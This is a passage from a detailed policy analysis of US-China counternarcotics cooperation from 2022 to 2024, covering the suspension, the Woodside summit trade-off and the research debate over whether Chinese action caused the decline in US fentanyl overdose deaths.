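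The State Department's 2023 report still described a Justice Department lawyer whose job was to meet Chinese prosecutors and judges. The State Department was also still funding a training programme for selected MPS drug units, though the pandemic had prevented any training. The continued funding suggests that the US government probably did not consider the relationship finished.

The suspension's effect on formal legal assistance is the hardest to judge. The State Department reported that many requests from both countries remained unfulfilled, so the United States had also failed to fulfill some of China's. The department did not say how many requests were unfulfilled or which ones predated the suspension. Scolaro had found only a few notable cases under the agreement even before 2020, so suspending it may have ended very little cooperation.

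China also kept its 2019 controls on fentanyl, and in June 2023 its government said it was scheduling three more precursors, presumably the three, including 4-AP, that UN members had put under international control in March 2022. By February 2024 the government had given no further details. China owed this step to all members of the convention, so suspending cooperation with the United States gave it no legal reason to delay.

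Chinese officials say that a DEA message in June 2023 led to the later convictions in Wuhan. If they are right, tips could still get through by then. There is firmer evidence that officials had resumed contact. According to Felbab-Brown's *What We Learned from the Testimony of the DEA Administrator*, Blinken asked for a counternarcotics working group when he visited Beijing that June. On 27 July, Milgram (2023), in *Statement of Anne Milgram*, told a House subcommittee that the DEA had held "productive engagements" with Chinese counterparts in Beijing and Washington in recent weeks. Drug officials were therefore meeting again nearly four months before the presidents announced that cooperation would resume. The summary introducing Felbab-Brown and Dews' interview goes too far in describing "zero law enforcement cooperation" for over two years before that announcement. There was very little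 cooperation, but officials were in contact during part of that time.

What Chinese police did at home in these months is less clear. In testimony to a House committee, published by Brookings, Felbab-Brown said China "purposefully failed" to act adequately against the networks that exported precursors and laundered cartel money. The failure is easy to believe, because sellers kept advertising openly, but it is harder to establish that it was deliberate. Chinese police were already doing little about unlisted chemicals before August 2022, and the testimony gives no example of a case they dropped because of the suspension.

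The Washington Times (2022) reported that former and serving American officials feared that ending the talks would sharply increase deaths. It also reported that fentanyl seizures were already soaring, with customs officers taking 2,130 pounds in July, the month before the suspension. A rise in deaths in late 2022 would therefore have been hard to blame on the suspension, and deaths began to fall in mid-2023, while it was still in force.

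### American pressure without a channel

Without Chinese police to work with, the United States acted against Chinese sellers directly and tried to embarrass the Chinese government. By December 2022, the Treasury had sanctioned more than 20 people and companies in mainland China and Hong Kong over fentanyl. By February 2024 the total was more than 65, including traffickers in xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix with fentanyl, and nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids. The sanctions freeze the targets' assets within American jurisdiction, bar Americans from dealing with them and keep them out of the United States.

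On 14 April 2023 the Justice Department announced charges against 28 members and associates of the Chapitos, the Sinaloa cartel faction led by the sons of the Mexican drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. The defendants included precursor suppliers in China. The Treasury sanctioned two Chinese chemical companies the same day.

On 23 June prosecutors charged four Chinese companies and eight people. Milgram called these the first charges against companies that supply fentanyl precursors. The Congressional Research Service counts three companies in June, perhaps because it groups the cases differently. It also reports that the Justice Department indicted eight more companies and 12 of their executives in September. The department made those indictments public in early October.

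The June charges applied the American answer to China's claim that it could not prosecute people for selling unlisted goods. Prosecutors alleged that the companies had told customers how to mix and substitute ingredients and had employed chemists to deal with problems.

The United States also looked for allies, and in July it launched the Global Coalition to Address Synthetic Drug Threats. More than 80 countries attended the first online meeting, and nearly 100 eventually joined the coalition. China did not take part. Its embassy said it hoped the United States would first "take concrete action to address China's concerns", according to *US wants coalition of nations to engage China in curbing synthetic drugs*, a Reuters story in Marianas Variety.

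In September 2023 Biden put China on the Majors List, the annual U.S. list of major drug-producing and drug-transit countries. Congress had made this possible in 2022 by extending the list's criteria to synthetic drugs and their precursors. The United States also refused visas to some Chinese officials and to executives of chemical and drug companies, according to Felbab-Brown, who doesn't say how many or when.

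### Whether the pressure raised the cost to China

Felbab-Brown makes the best case that outside pressure influenced China. China usually plays a large part in drug diplomacy, and both the coalition and the Majors List hurt its reputation for toughness on drugs. The coalition mattered because other governments had complaints too. Southeast Asian governments complained of methamphetamine made from Chinese precursors, and European governments complained of nitazenes. China especially values its standing with the Southeast Asian governments. Felbab-Brown wrote that summer that China had been caught off guard diplomatically after choosing not to attend. Her argument is an inference from China's usual behaviour, but a reasonable one.

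The sanctions and charges fell mainly on small sellers and affected the Chinese government only indirectly. The charges put sellers at risk of arrest when they traveled abroad, as happened to the two employees who had left Fiji. Chinese officials seem to have noticed this risk. The Congressional Research Service reported that, after the November summit, China's narcotics commission warned sellers that other countries might act against them over goods not controlled in China.

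The order of events is a reason not to give the pressure too much credit for the recovery. Drug officials were meeting again by July 2023. The April sanctions and June charges came before or around the time of those meetings, but the Majors List and the charges against the eight companies came afterwards and can't have caused China to resume them. Those later measures may have affected what China agreed to in November. The embassy had warned in April that indictments and sanctions would "add more obstacles" to cooperation, but the pressure evidently did not prevent a recovery, since the DEA reported productive meetings within about five weeks of the June charges.

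Both governments also had larger reasons to talk. Felbab-Brown attributes the return to cooperation more to Chinese strategy than to American diplomacy. China's economy had slowed, and both governments wanted to reduce the risk of a clash as their ships and aircraft came close to one another. Fentanyl was one of the easier subjects to agree on.

China also got the police forensic institute removed from the Entity List. Chinese officials had asked for this in March 2022, before Pelosi's visit, and did not drop the request during fifteen months of sanctions, charges and bad publicity. The South China Morning Post's *China 'not willing' to cooperate on fentanyl crisis until institute was removed* reports that Matthew Axelrod, the Commerce Department official in charge of enforcing export controls, told a House subcommittee that the United States removed the institute because the listing was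 "an impediment to getting China's cooperation on fentanyl". This suggests that pressure alone was not enough to restore cooperation.

But China did not get everything on its March 2022 list. The United States had not yet permanently banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class, had kept its tariffs, and had become louder in its criticism. Pressure may therefore have helped persuade China to accept a single concession in return for cooperation. A shared wish to calm relations could have had the same effect, and the two came too close together in time to separate their effects.

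The Majors List was a poor bargaining tool. American presidents have kept China on it every year since 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, including the years when the two countries were cooperating again. Chinese officials could not expect to get off the list just by answering American tips.

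## November 2023 to 2024: what each side gave at Woodside and what resumed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed to resume cooperation against illicit drugs. They also agreed to set up a working group for "ongoing communication and law enforcement coordination", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). Biden told reporters afterwards that the agreement would significantly reduce the flow of precursors and pill presses from China to the Western Hemisphere. Traffickers use pill presses to turn powder into fake tablets. Asked whether he trusted Xi, Biden answered "trust but verify", according to the White House's *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023). He gave no figure, deadline or method of verification, and did not mention what the United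 States would give in return.

### The American concession

The next day the Commerce Department took the MPS's Institute of Forensic Science off the Entity List. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who is on the list. It can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023). Every department had therefore agreed to the removal by then. The rule's docket number begins with 231114, which looks like the date 14 November. If it is, officials had settled the exchange before the presidents met.

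The concession was also easier to reverse than to grant, because removing the institute from the list required a unanimous vote of the departments, while putting it back required only a majority. Washington therefore kept some leverage after the removal, although using it would probably have ended the cooperation it had sought in return.

The bureau had listed the institute in 2020 over Xinjiang. It did not mention Xinjiang when it removed the institute, and it gave no reason for the removal. At a briefing, State Department spokesman Matt Miller said the listing was "a barrier to achieving cooperation on stopping the trafficking of precursor chemicals", and that removing the institute was appropriate given what China was willing to do about precursors. Ching (2023) reported these remarks in *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* for Voice of America, the US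 government's international broadcaster.

Chinese state media described the same decision as a correction. *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics* (Yu, 2023), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called the removal a practice to "rectify its errors" in its headline. *Narcotics body urges compliance after sanctions lifted* (Yang, 2023), in China Daily, quoted Chen Wenxin of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing research body, who complained that Washington had demanded more help with drugs while "unreasonably" sanctioning the Chinese institutions that worked on them.

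These descriptions imply different obligations for China. If the removal was a concession in exchange for cooperation, China owed the United States continued help, but if it only corrected a wrong, China owed little. The two governments had a similar dispute over the 2019 fentanyl ban, but in 2023 the American concession was at least public, and the United States made it within a day.

Several Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's oversight subcommittee criticised the administration for trading the entity list removal for Chinese help with fentanyl, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *Republicans decry trade of entity list removal for China's help on fentanyl*. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer in the United States, told Ching that fentanyl was a grave concern, but so was Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs.

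Even if the trade worked, there is a good argument against it. The United States had sanctioned the institute over human rights, then lifted the sanction to get China's help against drugs, without claiming that the institute had changed its conduct. Other sanctioned bodies could reasonably conclude that their governments can get them off the list by offering help with something else. On the other hand, the rule removed only the institute, not the eight companies that the Commerce Department had announced alongside it in 2020. Synthetic opioids were also killing more than 70,000 Americans a year, so even modest Chinese help could have been worth the embarrassment.

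### China's first steps

On 16 November, the day of the removal, the office of China's narcotics commission issued a notice to companies and individuals. According to Xinhua's *China cautions against sale of substances capable of producing narcotics* (2023), its 12 articles summarised existing Chinese law on drugs and precursors and set out the duties of chemical sellers, couriers and logistics firms. The notice warned sellers of unlisted chemicals about "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for foreign governments applying their laws abroad. The Washington Post reported that it also mentioned "fishing enforcement", or entrapment, by American authorities.

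The notice created no new offence. On unlisted chemicals, it gave sellers more reason to fear American police than Chinese police.

American officials nevertheless expected a lot from the notice. Shortly before the working group first met, one told reporters on a White House call that a similar notice in 2019 had led to a drastic fall in fentanyl shipments from China to the United States. The official expected the same for precursors. This was optimistic, because the 2019 notice had told companies about a new ban on the whole fentanyl class, whereas in 2023 most of the chemicals that illicit makers used were still legal to sell.

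The official said Chinese authorities had also shut down companies and blocked international payment accounts, starting around the time of the summit. The Washington Post reported 25 closures. The official called this China's first law enforcement action against sellers of synthetic drug chemicals since 2017. That claim seems too broad, because Felbab-Brown's testimony for Brookings describes China closing sellers' websites in 2019 and 2020, and a Shanghai court sentenced the trafficker Chen Jianping in 2021.

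China also reported 145 incidents to the INCB's database, its first reports in nearly three years. The official did not say how many involved fentanyl precursors or when the incidents had happened, so some may have come from a backlog.

The campaign did not stop sellers for long. Seven months after the summit, two salespeople for Chinese chemical companies and a Chinese reseller in Mexico told The Washington Post that business had paused and then resumed. A salesperson in Hubei province said their company had stopped selling a fentanyl precursor to Mexico for six weeks and started again in January. The reseller's suppliers resumed shipments within weeks and began labelling the parcels as soap powder.

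The reporters could not verify these sales, and three anonymous sellers are a small sample of a trade that, by the estimate of the intelligence firm Strider Technologies, involves about 1,500 Chinese entities. Still, a senior American official told the newspaper that small companies could quickly reopen under new names. The reporters found that Hubei Amarvel Biotech, which prosecutors in New York had charged in June 2023, seemed to have done so. After American authorities seized its website, the company reappeared online as Amarveltech, with the same products. Some of the 25 closed companies may have done the same.

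### The Counternarcotics Working Group

The working group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. Jennifer Daskal, the White House's deputy homeland security adviser, led an American delegation from the Justice, Homeland Security, State and Treasury departments and the White House drug policy office. It included DEA head Anne Milgram, the acting head of US customs, a Treasury official who worked on illicit finance, and Bruce Swartz, who handled international affairs at the Justice Department. Between them, the delegates were responsible for police tips, customs checks, payments and prosecutions. One American official called the working group an "enduring architecture" that would help the United States verify progress and push for more.

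Its agenda covered joint police work, the misuse of precursors and pill presses, drug traffickers' finances and cooperation in international bodies, according to the White House. American officials had more specific requests. At the summit they had asked China to warn its chemical industry and to act against companies that American agencies had identified, and they said China had done both. They now wanted things that would take continuous work:

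- China would keep acting on American tips as new sellers appeared.
- Chinese sellers would check who their customers were and label their shipments accurately.
- Chinese police would find suspicious sellers without waiting for a tip, for example by looking for companies that advertised large amounts of chemicals with little commercial use.

China's ambassador had appeared to reject customer checks in September 2022. American officials were now asking again, without publicly offering a new concession.

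China did make two new promises in Beijing, according to Felbab-Brown's testimony. It agreed to control exports of pill presses, which it had resisted for years to protect its economic interests. It also agreed to cooperate against money laundering, and representatives of Chinese banks, including the Bank of China, attended side meetings. Cooperation against money laundering was potentially more useful than controls on particular chemicals, because a seller can switch to an unlisted chemical in weeks but still has to get paid. Investigators who follow the payments can also find the people behind several products at once.

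There is less evidence that China kept the promise on pill presses. In the October 2024 interview with Dews, Felbab-Brown did not include pill presses in her list of China's steps since the summit.

At the first meeting, the Chinese police minister repeated that the relationship "gains from cooperation and loses from confrontation", Semafor reported. Felbab-Brown read this as a sign of what China expected in return. In the testimony, Felbab-Brown warned that a new crisis could interrupt the cooperation again. Neither government announced any measure to protect the working group from one.

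### The new controls of 2024

Rahul Gupta, head of the White House drug policy office, visited Beijing on 19 and 20 June 2024. During the visit China announced that it would control 46 more substances, including several synthetic opioids, according to the White House. The two sides also agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other about newly detected drugs and to continue meetings between their scientists.

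The 46 substances were finished drugs, which China controlled one by one. Felbab-Brown told Dews that China had scheduled the whole class of nitazenes that summer, but the Congressional Research Service dates the class control to after June 2025. The most likely explanation is that the 46 included some individual nitazenes. In October 2024 the DEA thanked China for recently scheduling the nitazene protonitazene. Controlling nitazenes individually leaves new variants legal, a gap that China had closed for fentanyl in 2019.

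In August 2024, Chinese authorities announced that they would control seven precursor chemicals from 1 September. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations scholar's testimony to a House subcommittee, lists three fentanyl precursors among them: 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl. The others were cannabidiol, a compound found in cannabis, and three groups of chemicals that illicit makers use mainly for other synthetic drugs.

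Controlling these three fentanyl precursors was China's most useful regulatory step of the year, but it was overdue. UN members had listed all three in March 2022, and Blinken was still asking China to control them when he visited Beijing in April 2024. The summit probably helped end the delay, but the controls gave the United States little beyond what China was already obliged to do.

In the Justice Department's *China-Based Chemical Manufacturing Companies and Employees Indicted for Alleged Fentanyl Manufacturing*, released on 24 October 2024, Milgram praised China for scheduling "piperidone", but Liu dates the control of 4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor, to 20 July 2025. Milgram may have meant 4-AP, which has a similar full name. At the end of 2024, China controlled five of the seven fentanyl precursors that are now on the international lists.

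### Arrests and the Hubei Aoks case

In June 2024, seven months after the summit, the Justice Department charged 24 people over a money-laundering scheme linked to the Sinaloa cartel, and China told American authorities that it had one person in custody. That person was probably the money-changer Tong. The Washington Post described the arrest as the first domestic one related to international drug trafficking that China had made public since the summit.

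The Chinese embassy in Washington told the newspaper that the two countries were working together on six trafficking cases. It also said the United States had supplied "clues" about other people and companies involved in laundering drug money, but that local police had found no evidence that the companies had committed drug crimes in China. Chinese police were therefore responding to some American tips. Outsiders can't tell whether the police found no evidence because the tips were weak or because they did not look very hard.

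In October the Justice Department unsealed charges in Florida against eight Chinese companies and eight people. It said five of the companies were no longer operating and acknowledged the MPS's efforts. This implies that Chinese police had closed them, but the department did not say so directly, and it reported no arrests.

The strongest case of the year involved Hubei Aoks Bio-Tech, a chemical company in Wuhan. A federal grand jury in Los Angeles indicted the company, its director and three employees in May 2024, and prosecutors announced the charges on 7 November. The details come from *China-based chemical company, its director and senior employees indicted* (2024), a release by the IRS, the American tax agency, whose investigators worked on the case. According to the indictment, the company exported chemicals to at least 100 countries, and its sales staff recommended precursors to suit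 each customer's market and suggested alternatives when one was unavailable. The indictment also alleges that between November 2016 and November 2023 the company sold 11 kilograms of fentanyl precursors and two kilograms of xylazine to an undercover agent in the United States. The shipping labels described the goods as furniture parts, vases and makeup.

The MPS told the Justice Department that it had run a parallel investigation, dissolved the company and arrested all four people. One appears in the American indictment only under the alias "Jessie Lee". If the Chinese count is right, Chinese police had identified someone whom American prosecutors could not name. Prosecutors had waited almost six months to announce the indictment. The delay would have given Chinese police time to make arrests before the suspects knew about the charges, though the department did not give that reason. It would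 also have addressed China's 2019 complaint about indictments without warning.

It is less clear whether the case overcame the legal problem with unlisted chemicals. The Justice Department noted that xylazine and one of the precursors were not on China's lists at the time of the investigation, but that China had since added them. The company was also accused of selling several other chemicals, some of which may already have been illegal in China. The department did not report what the Chinese charges were. ICE, the US immigration and customs enforcement agency, reported that the MPS was still coordinating with the Justice Department on the investigation. Liu thinks the case shows that Beijing can act against particular companies when politics allows, but that it does not prove systematic enforcement.

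### How 2024 measures up

In the April 2024 testimony, Felbab-Brown proposed five signs of how serious China was: whether it acted on American intelligence, whether it shared its own, how many people it arrested and prosecuted, how consistently it supervised its chemical and drug companies, and whether it would adopt customer checks. Felbab-Brown advised against judging China by American overdose deaths, because they can lag behind changes in supply by months or years.

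China did best on sharing intelligence and acting on it. Felbab-Brown told Dews in October that intelligence was moving in both directions. According to Liu, *Controlling Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, claimed more than a hundred information exchanges since 2024. Liu notes that American officials have not published enough to check the claim. An "exchange" could also be anything from a list of suspects to a routine message. The United States has not published how many tips it sent, so nobody outside the two governments can calculate how often China acted on them.

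The record on arrests was poor. The announcements from June and November add up to five people in custody, although American prosecutors had charged dozens of companies in China. China had warned early in 2024 that it would not be able to mount many prosecutions. The true number of arrests may be higher, because Wuhan police were apparently investigating the Xias, a father and son whom a court sentenced in 2026, throughout 2024, and neither government seems to have publicised the case at the time.

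Supervision of companies improved more in official rules and claims than in practice. Besides the new lists, the embassy cited an online campaign that it said had closed 14 platforms and removed 1,016 online shops. The Washington Post confirmed that some Chinese sites had begun blocking searches for precursors, but found sellers advertising on a dozen other platforms, including one who disguised an advertisement as a song on SoundCloud. An agent for one chemical company said the only recent change was that local officials had added its staff to a WeChat group, where they received reminders of the rules.

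China did not adopt customer checks. In the testimony, Felbab-Brown attributed its reluctance to their cost.

On 1 October 2024, before the Justice Department announced the Florida and Hubei Aoks cases, Felbab-Brown scored the cooperation "between 4 and 5, maybe" out of 10 and called what China had done so far "quite low hanging fruit". Those cases included the first group of arrests, which might justify a higher score, but only slightly, since the arrests covered four people at one company. In its drug report of March 2025, the State Department called China's enforcement "uneven and opaque", according to the Congressional Research Service, and found that China had often not acted against companies selling unlisted precursors.

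Liu suggests better measures, such as refused export licences, customs seizures, prosecutions and blocked payments. Neither government published regular figures for any of these in 2024. American officials might have had such figures privately, but voters and legislators had to judge the bargain from press releases, and both governments had reasons to make it look successful.

### Which of the eight measures came back

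The Woodside summit covered more than drugs, so we can compare what happened to each of the eight measures China announced in August 2022.

| Measure of August 2022 | What happened at Woodside or afterwards | Visible American price |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | Presidents agreed on 15 November 2023 to resume telephone calls | None |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | Presidents announced resumption on 15 November 2023 | None |
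| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Presidents announced resumption on 15 November 2023 | None |
| Climate talks | Envoys were already talking before the summit; presidents backed a climate working group on 15 November 2023 | None |
| Counternarcotics | Presidents announced resumption on 15 November 2023; working group met on 30 January 2024 | Removal of the police forensic institute from the Entity List, 16 November 2023 |
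| Return of illegal immigrants | Not in the White House readout | None at Woodside |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Not in the White House readout | None at Woodside |
| Transnational crime | Not in the White House readout, apart from drugs; some joint work on drug money in 2024 | None at Woodside |

Five of the eight suspended channels resumed at or around the Woodside summit. Military calls, climate talks and drug investigations have little in common except that China had stopped them over Taiwan, so the simplest explanation is that both governments wanted better relations. Felbab-Brown also gives this as the main reason China resumed drug cooperation.

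It is harder to explain why China apparently got a concession for drug cooperation but not for military contacts. Biden called the return of those contacts "critically important", yet the United States made no visible concession for them. If China had simply demanded something for whatever Washington wanted most, it would probably have done so for military contacts too. One possibility is that China also wanted the military calls, since an accidental clash would hurt both countries, while it had less to gain from policing chemicals that mostly killed Americans. Another is that the removal of the institute was partly in return for the whole package, and American officials linked it to fentanyl because that was the easiest way to defend it. There may also have been private concessions. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but Miller and the Commerce Department's Matthew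 Axelrod both tied the removal specifically to drugs.

China's actions later in 2024 fit a simple one-time exchange less well. The United States made no further visible concession that year, but China announced the 46 controls in June, the seven precursors in August and the Hubei Aoks arrests by November. It may have been carrying out its Woodside promises in stages. But China announced the 46 controls during Gupta's visit, and news of the arrests came in the month when Biden and Xi met again and, according to the White House, reviewed their cooperation on drugs. The timing suggests that Chinese officials were also using drug cooperation to keep relations steady.

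China had suspended four kinds of law enforcement cooperation in 2022, and the presidents publicly restored only one at Woodside. The White House readout did not mention legal assistance, the one law enforcement area in which China had signed an agreement not to suspend cooperation. At least some police cooperation on other crimes also resumed, since China returned an American wanted for alleged child sexual assault in July 2024.

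## Did Chinese action reduce the supply of fentanyl?

The United States lifted a sanction to get China's help against fentanyl, which was worth doing only if that help reduced the supply. Overdose deaths fell steeply around the time cooperation resumed, but the fall began about five months before the Woodside summit, while China was still officially refusing to cooperate. Researchers disagree about whether China contributed much to the decline.

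### How many people died

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts overdose deaths in several ways, and people who argue about the cause often mix them. The figures are final for calendar years up to 2024. Those for 2025 are provisional, and the CDC revises them as late reports arrive. Liu gave Congress both kinds in June 2026. The last row of the table is the difference between the other two rows.

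| Deaths | 2023 (final) | 2024 (final) | 2025 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drug overdoses | 105,007 | 79,384 | 68,632 |
| Involving synthetic opioids, chiefly fentanyl | 72,776 | 47,735 | 37,393 |
| All other overdoses | 32,231 | 31,649 | 31,239 |

Almost the whole fall was therefore in deaths involving synthetic opioids. The fall was also more than twice as large in 2024 as in 2025. But in November 2026 the White House said that most of the gains had come in the previous 18 months, a claim that drug policy researchers called misleading, according to NPR's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026).

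Calendar-year totals don't show the month in which overdose deaths peaked, so researchers use running totals for the previous twelve months. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (2026), by Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, puts the peak at 112,418 deaths in the twelve months to August 2023, and the total for the twelve months to April 2026 at 66,937. *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026) dates the peak to June 2023. A running total starts to fall only when one month's deaths drop below those of the same month a year earlier. Monthly deaths had therefore probably stopped rising before that summer, which makes it harder to credit the decline to anything that happened in the autumn.

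### The evidence for a supply shock

In January 2026 Kasey Vangelov of the University of Maryland and five colleagues published *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* in *Science*. They claimed that fentanyl became scarcer from about mid-2023 and, more cautiously, that the scarcity was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

Vangelov and colleagues based their evidence of scarcity partly on the DEA's tests of seized powder, in which average purity fell from around 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024. Seizures of fentanyl fell by 37%, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026). Vangelov and colleagues also searched Reddit for posts by people who use fentanyl. Complaints of a shortage rose in July 2023, spiked later that year and stayed high in 2024.

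The reason to suspect a Chinese cause is that opioid deaths fell in Canada at roughly the same time as in the United States. Mexican traffickers supply most fentanyl in the United States, but criminals inside Canada make most of what Canadians use, so a crackdown in Mexico or on the American border should have had little effect in Canada. The two countries also have different policies on drug users. But producers in both Mexico and Canada bought precursors from China. The Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses* quotes Jonathan Caulkins of Carnegie Mellon University, one of Vangelov's co-authors, as saying that "one story is something happened in China, whether it was official action or otherwise".

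The words "or otherwise" matter because a parallel fall in two countries might show where a shortage began, but it can't show who caused it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests*, the researchers acknowledged that the fall in deaths came before the summit and that outsiders can't easily judge the extent of China's crackdown. They also warned against assuming that the shortage would last. Maryland Today's *Study*, an article on the University of Maryland's news site, was less careful and called restrictions on precursors in China the most likely reason that fentanyl became scarcer.

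### Whether supply really shrank

Critics have attacked the purity figures most. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the purity series from a DEA chart and compared it with deaths in each region of the United States. Purity doubled between July 2022 and September 2023, from 12.8% to 25.8%. If purity drove deaths, deaths should have risen too. They rose by 9% in the West but fell by 15% in the South, 20% in the Northeast and 45% in the Midwest.

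From October 2023 to September 2024, fentanyl purity dropped by more than half, and fentanyl deaths dropped by between 44% and 49% in every region. Dasgupta and colleagues warn that many things were falling in those years. Vangelov and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, where 1 is a perfect match. Deaths correlated more strongly, at 0.63, with consumer price inflation, which has no obvious way of causing overdoses.

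Part of the rise and fall in purity may also come from which seizures the DEA chose to test. In 2023 and 2024 the agency concentrated on seizures of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer than what dealers sell on the street.

These are good reasons to distrust the purity series, but they don't rule out a shortage. Dasgupta and colleagues had only 15 months of rising purity, 12 months of falling purity, and a single national purity figure for four different regions, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Deaths also fell by a strikingly similar proportion in all four regions after October 2023. Midgette and Reuter, who also co-wrote the Science paper, interpret the national downturn as having sped up the fall in states already past their peak and reversed the trend in states where deaths were still rising.

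Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that recovery from the pandemic could have produced a nationwide fall in deaths, and note that deaths from stimulants such as methamphetamine fell too. But many stimulant deaths also involve fentanyl, and Midgette and Reuter found that those without it stayed essentially flat, which is hard to explain by a general social recovery. *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by three of Vangelov's co-authors, partly reproduced on the website QOSHE, adds that the fall began well after lockdowns ended and continued for two years.

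Urine tests from people in treatment for drug use give a measure that doesn't depend on what police seize. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2026) reports that fentanyl concentrations in these tests fell by 65% in the South, 38% in the Northeast and 34% in the Midwest between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. In the West they fell by 59% up to the third quarter of 2024 and then rose. These results support the idea that people were taking less fentanyl, but they can't show whether this was because dealers had less to sell or because users had become more careful.

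Street prices are hard to interpret as evidence about supply. The Inter-American Dialogue notes that the street price of fentanyl has not risen, which some researchers take as a sign that demand shrank along with supply. But if the purity figures are even roughly right, a flat price is compatible with a serious shortage, because a bag that costs the same and contains less than half as much fentanyl is more than twice as expensive per gram of fentanyl.

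### The timing problem

A shortage of precursors takes time to reach drug users, and cooks and dealers may hold stocks. A Chinese crackdown would probably have had to begin by spring 2023 to reduce deaths that June. China had suspended counternarcotics cooperation in August 2022.

Keith Humphreys, a co-author of the Science paper and a former White House drug policy adviser, suggests that China began cracking down months before the agreement. This is possible because drug officials from the two countries were meeting again by July 2023. Vanda Felbab-Brown doubts it. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that relations were still tense and that Beijing would have wanted to publicise its enforcement.

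The public evidence favours Felbab-Brown. When the Chinese embassy defended China's record to the newspaper, it said that China had shut down 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements between October 2023 and August 2025. If there had been a crackdown in the spring of 2023, the embassy would have had good reason to include it. The one Chinese investigation known from that period also didn't bring quick results. The DEA's tip about the Xias, the father and son in Wuhan, reportedly came in June 2023, but their illegal sales continued until July 2024.

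China's national police figures don't help much either. Chinese police handled more than 200 drug-manufacturing cases in 2023 and seized over 740 tonnes of materials, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police seize 25.9 tonnes of drugs in 2023* (2024). The report gives neither monthly figures nor the share related to fentanyl. China's narcotics commission reported 274 cases and presented them as a sign that domestic drug production was recovering, according to Caixin Global's *Drug Trafficking Into China Surges After Pandemic Curbs Lifted, Report Says* (2024).

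Chinese sellers may also have cut back because they feared American prosecutors. The United States charged suppliers in China in April and June 2023, and the two employees expelled from Fiji were in American custody by that June. If fear reduced sales, the cause was American pressure rather than the cooperation channel. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, and the April charges came only weeks before deaths began to fall.

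The timing of events after the summit is much more consistent with Chinese action having reduced supply. Purity fell from October 2023, and deaths fell fastest in 2024 in every region. The DEA's 2025 threat assessment reported that many Mexican cooks were having difficulty getting key precursors, and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling them abroad. So Chinese action may have deepened a decline that something else had started.

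Even this more modest claim has problems. Three Chinese sellers told The Washington Post that business had resumed within weeks of the first crackdown, and an employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told The Philadelphia Inquirer that selling controlled chemicals abroad was still "not much trouble". China did not control 4-AP and two other fentanyl precursors until September 2024, after most of that year's fall had happened.

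Traffickers would normally find other suppliers too. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says precursors also come from India and Myanmar. Earlier shortages were often brief. After China controlled carfentanil, a much stronger relative of fentanyl, in 2017, American overdose deaths dipped in 2018 and rose again in 2019, according to Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*. Caulkins finds it puzzling that traffickers have not replaced their Chinese suppliers this time. Either Chinese controls worked unusually well or something besides precursors was limiting the market.

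### Other explanations

The Sinaloa cartel may have cut production itself. In October 2023, banners in the name of its Chapitos faction appeared in Sinaloa, announcing a ban on making or selling fentanyl there. Press reports date the order some months earlier, which would fit the start of the fall better than any known Chinese step. The ban may have been for show, since American prosecutors had charged the faction's leaders that April. It also can't explain the fall in Canada, and it would have left Mexican cooks with too many precursors, but the DEA says they had too few. The civil war within the cartel began only around September 2024, so it may have prolonged the shortage but can't have started it.

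Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became available without a prescription in the United States in March 2023. The timing fits, but Midgette and Reuter doubt that this made a large difference. An early study found that only about 9% of pharmacies stocked it. Ambulance crews treated 25% to 30% fewer overdoses with naloxone in 2025 than in 2022, while the share of patients who had received it before the crew arrived rose only from about 16% to 20%. That share should have risen much further if bystanders had been saving many more people. Fewer people seem to have been overdosing.

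Treatment has a similar problem. From January 2023, Congress's repeal of a special licence requirement let many more clinicians prescribe buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. The number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients hardly changed.

The pool of people at risk may also have shrunk. Fentanyl killed about 403,000 people in the United States between 2015 and 2023, and fewer young people seem to have started using it. CDC specialists wrote in *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* that fewer Americans had become exposed to prescription opioids, and that one model published in 2022 had predicted a peak in opioid deaths in 2023. That prediction did not depend on Chinese action. But a shrinking pool should reduce deaths gradually. Midgette and Reuter cite a forecast that opioid deaths would decline from 80,000 in 2022 to 60,000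 in 2032, but deaths had already fallen below 60,000 by 2024.

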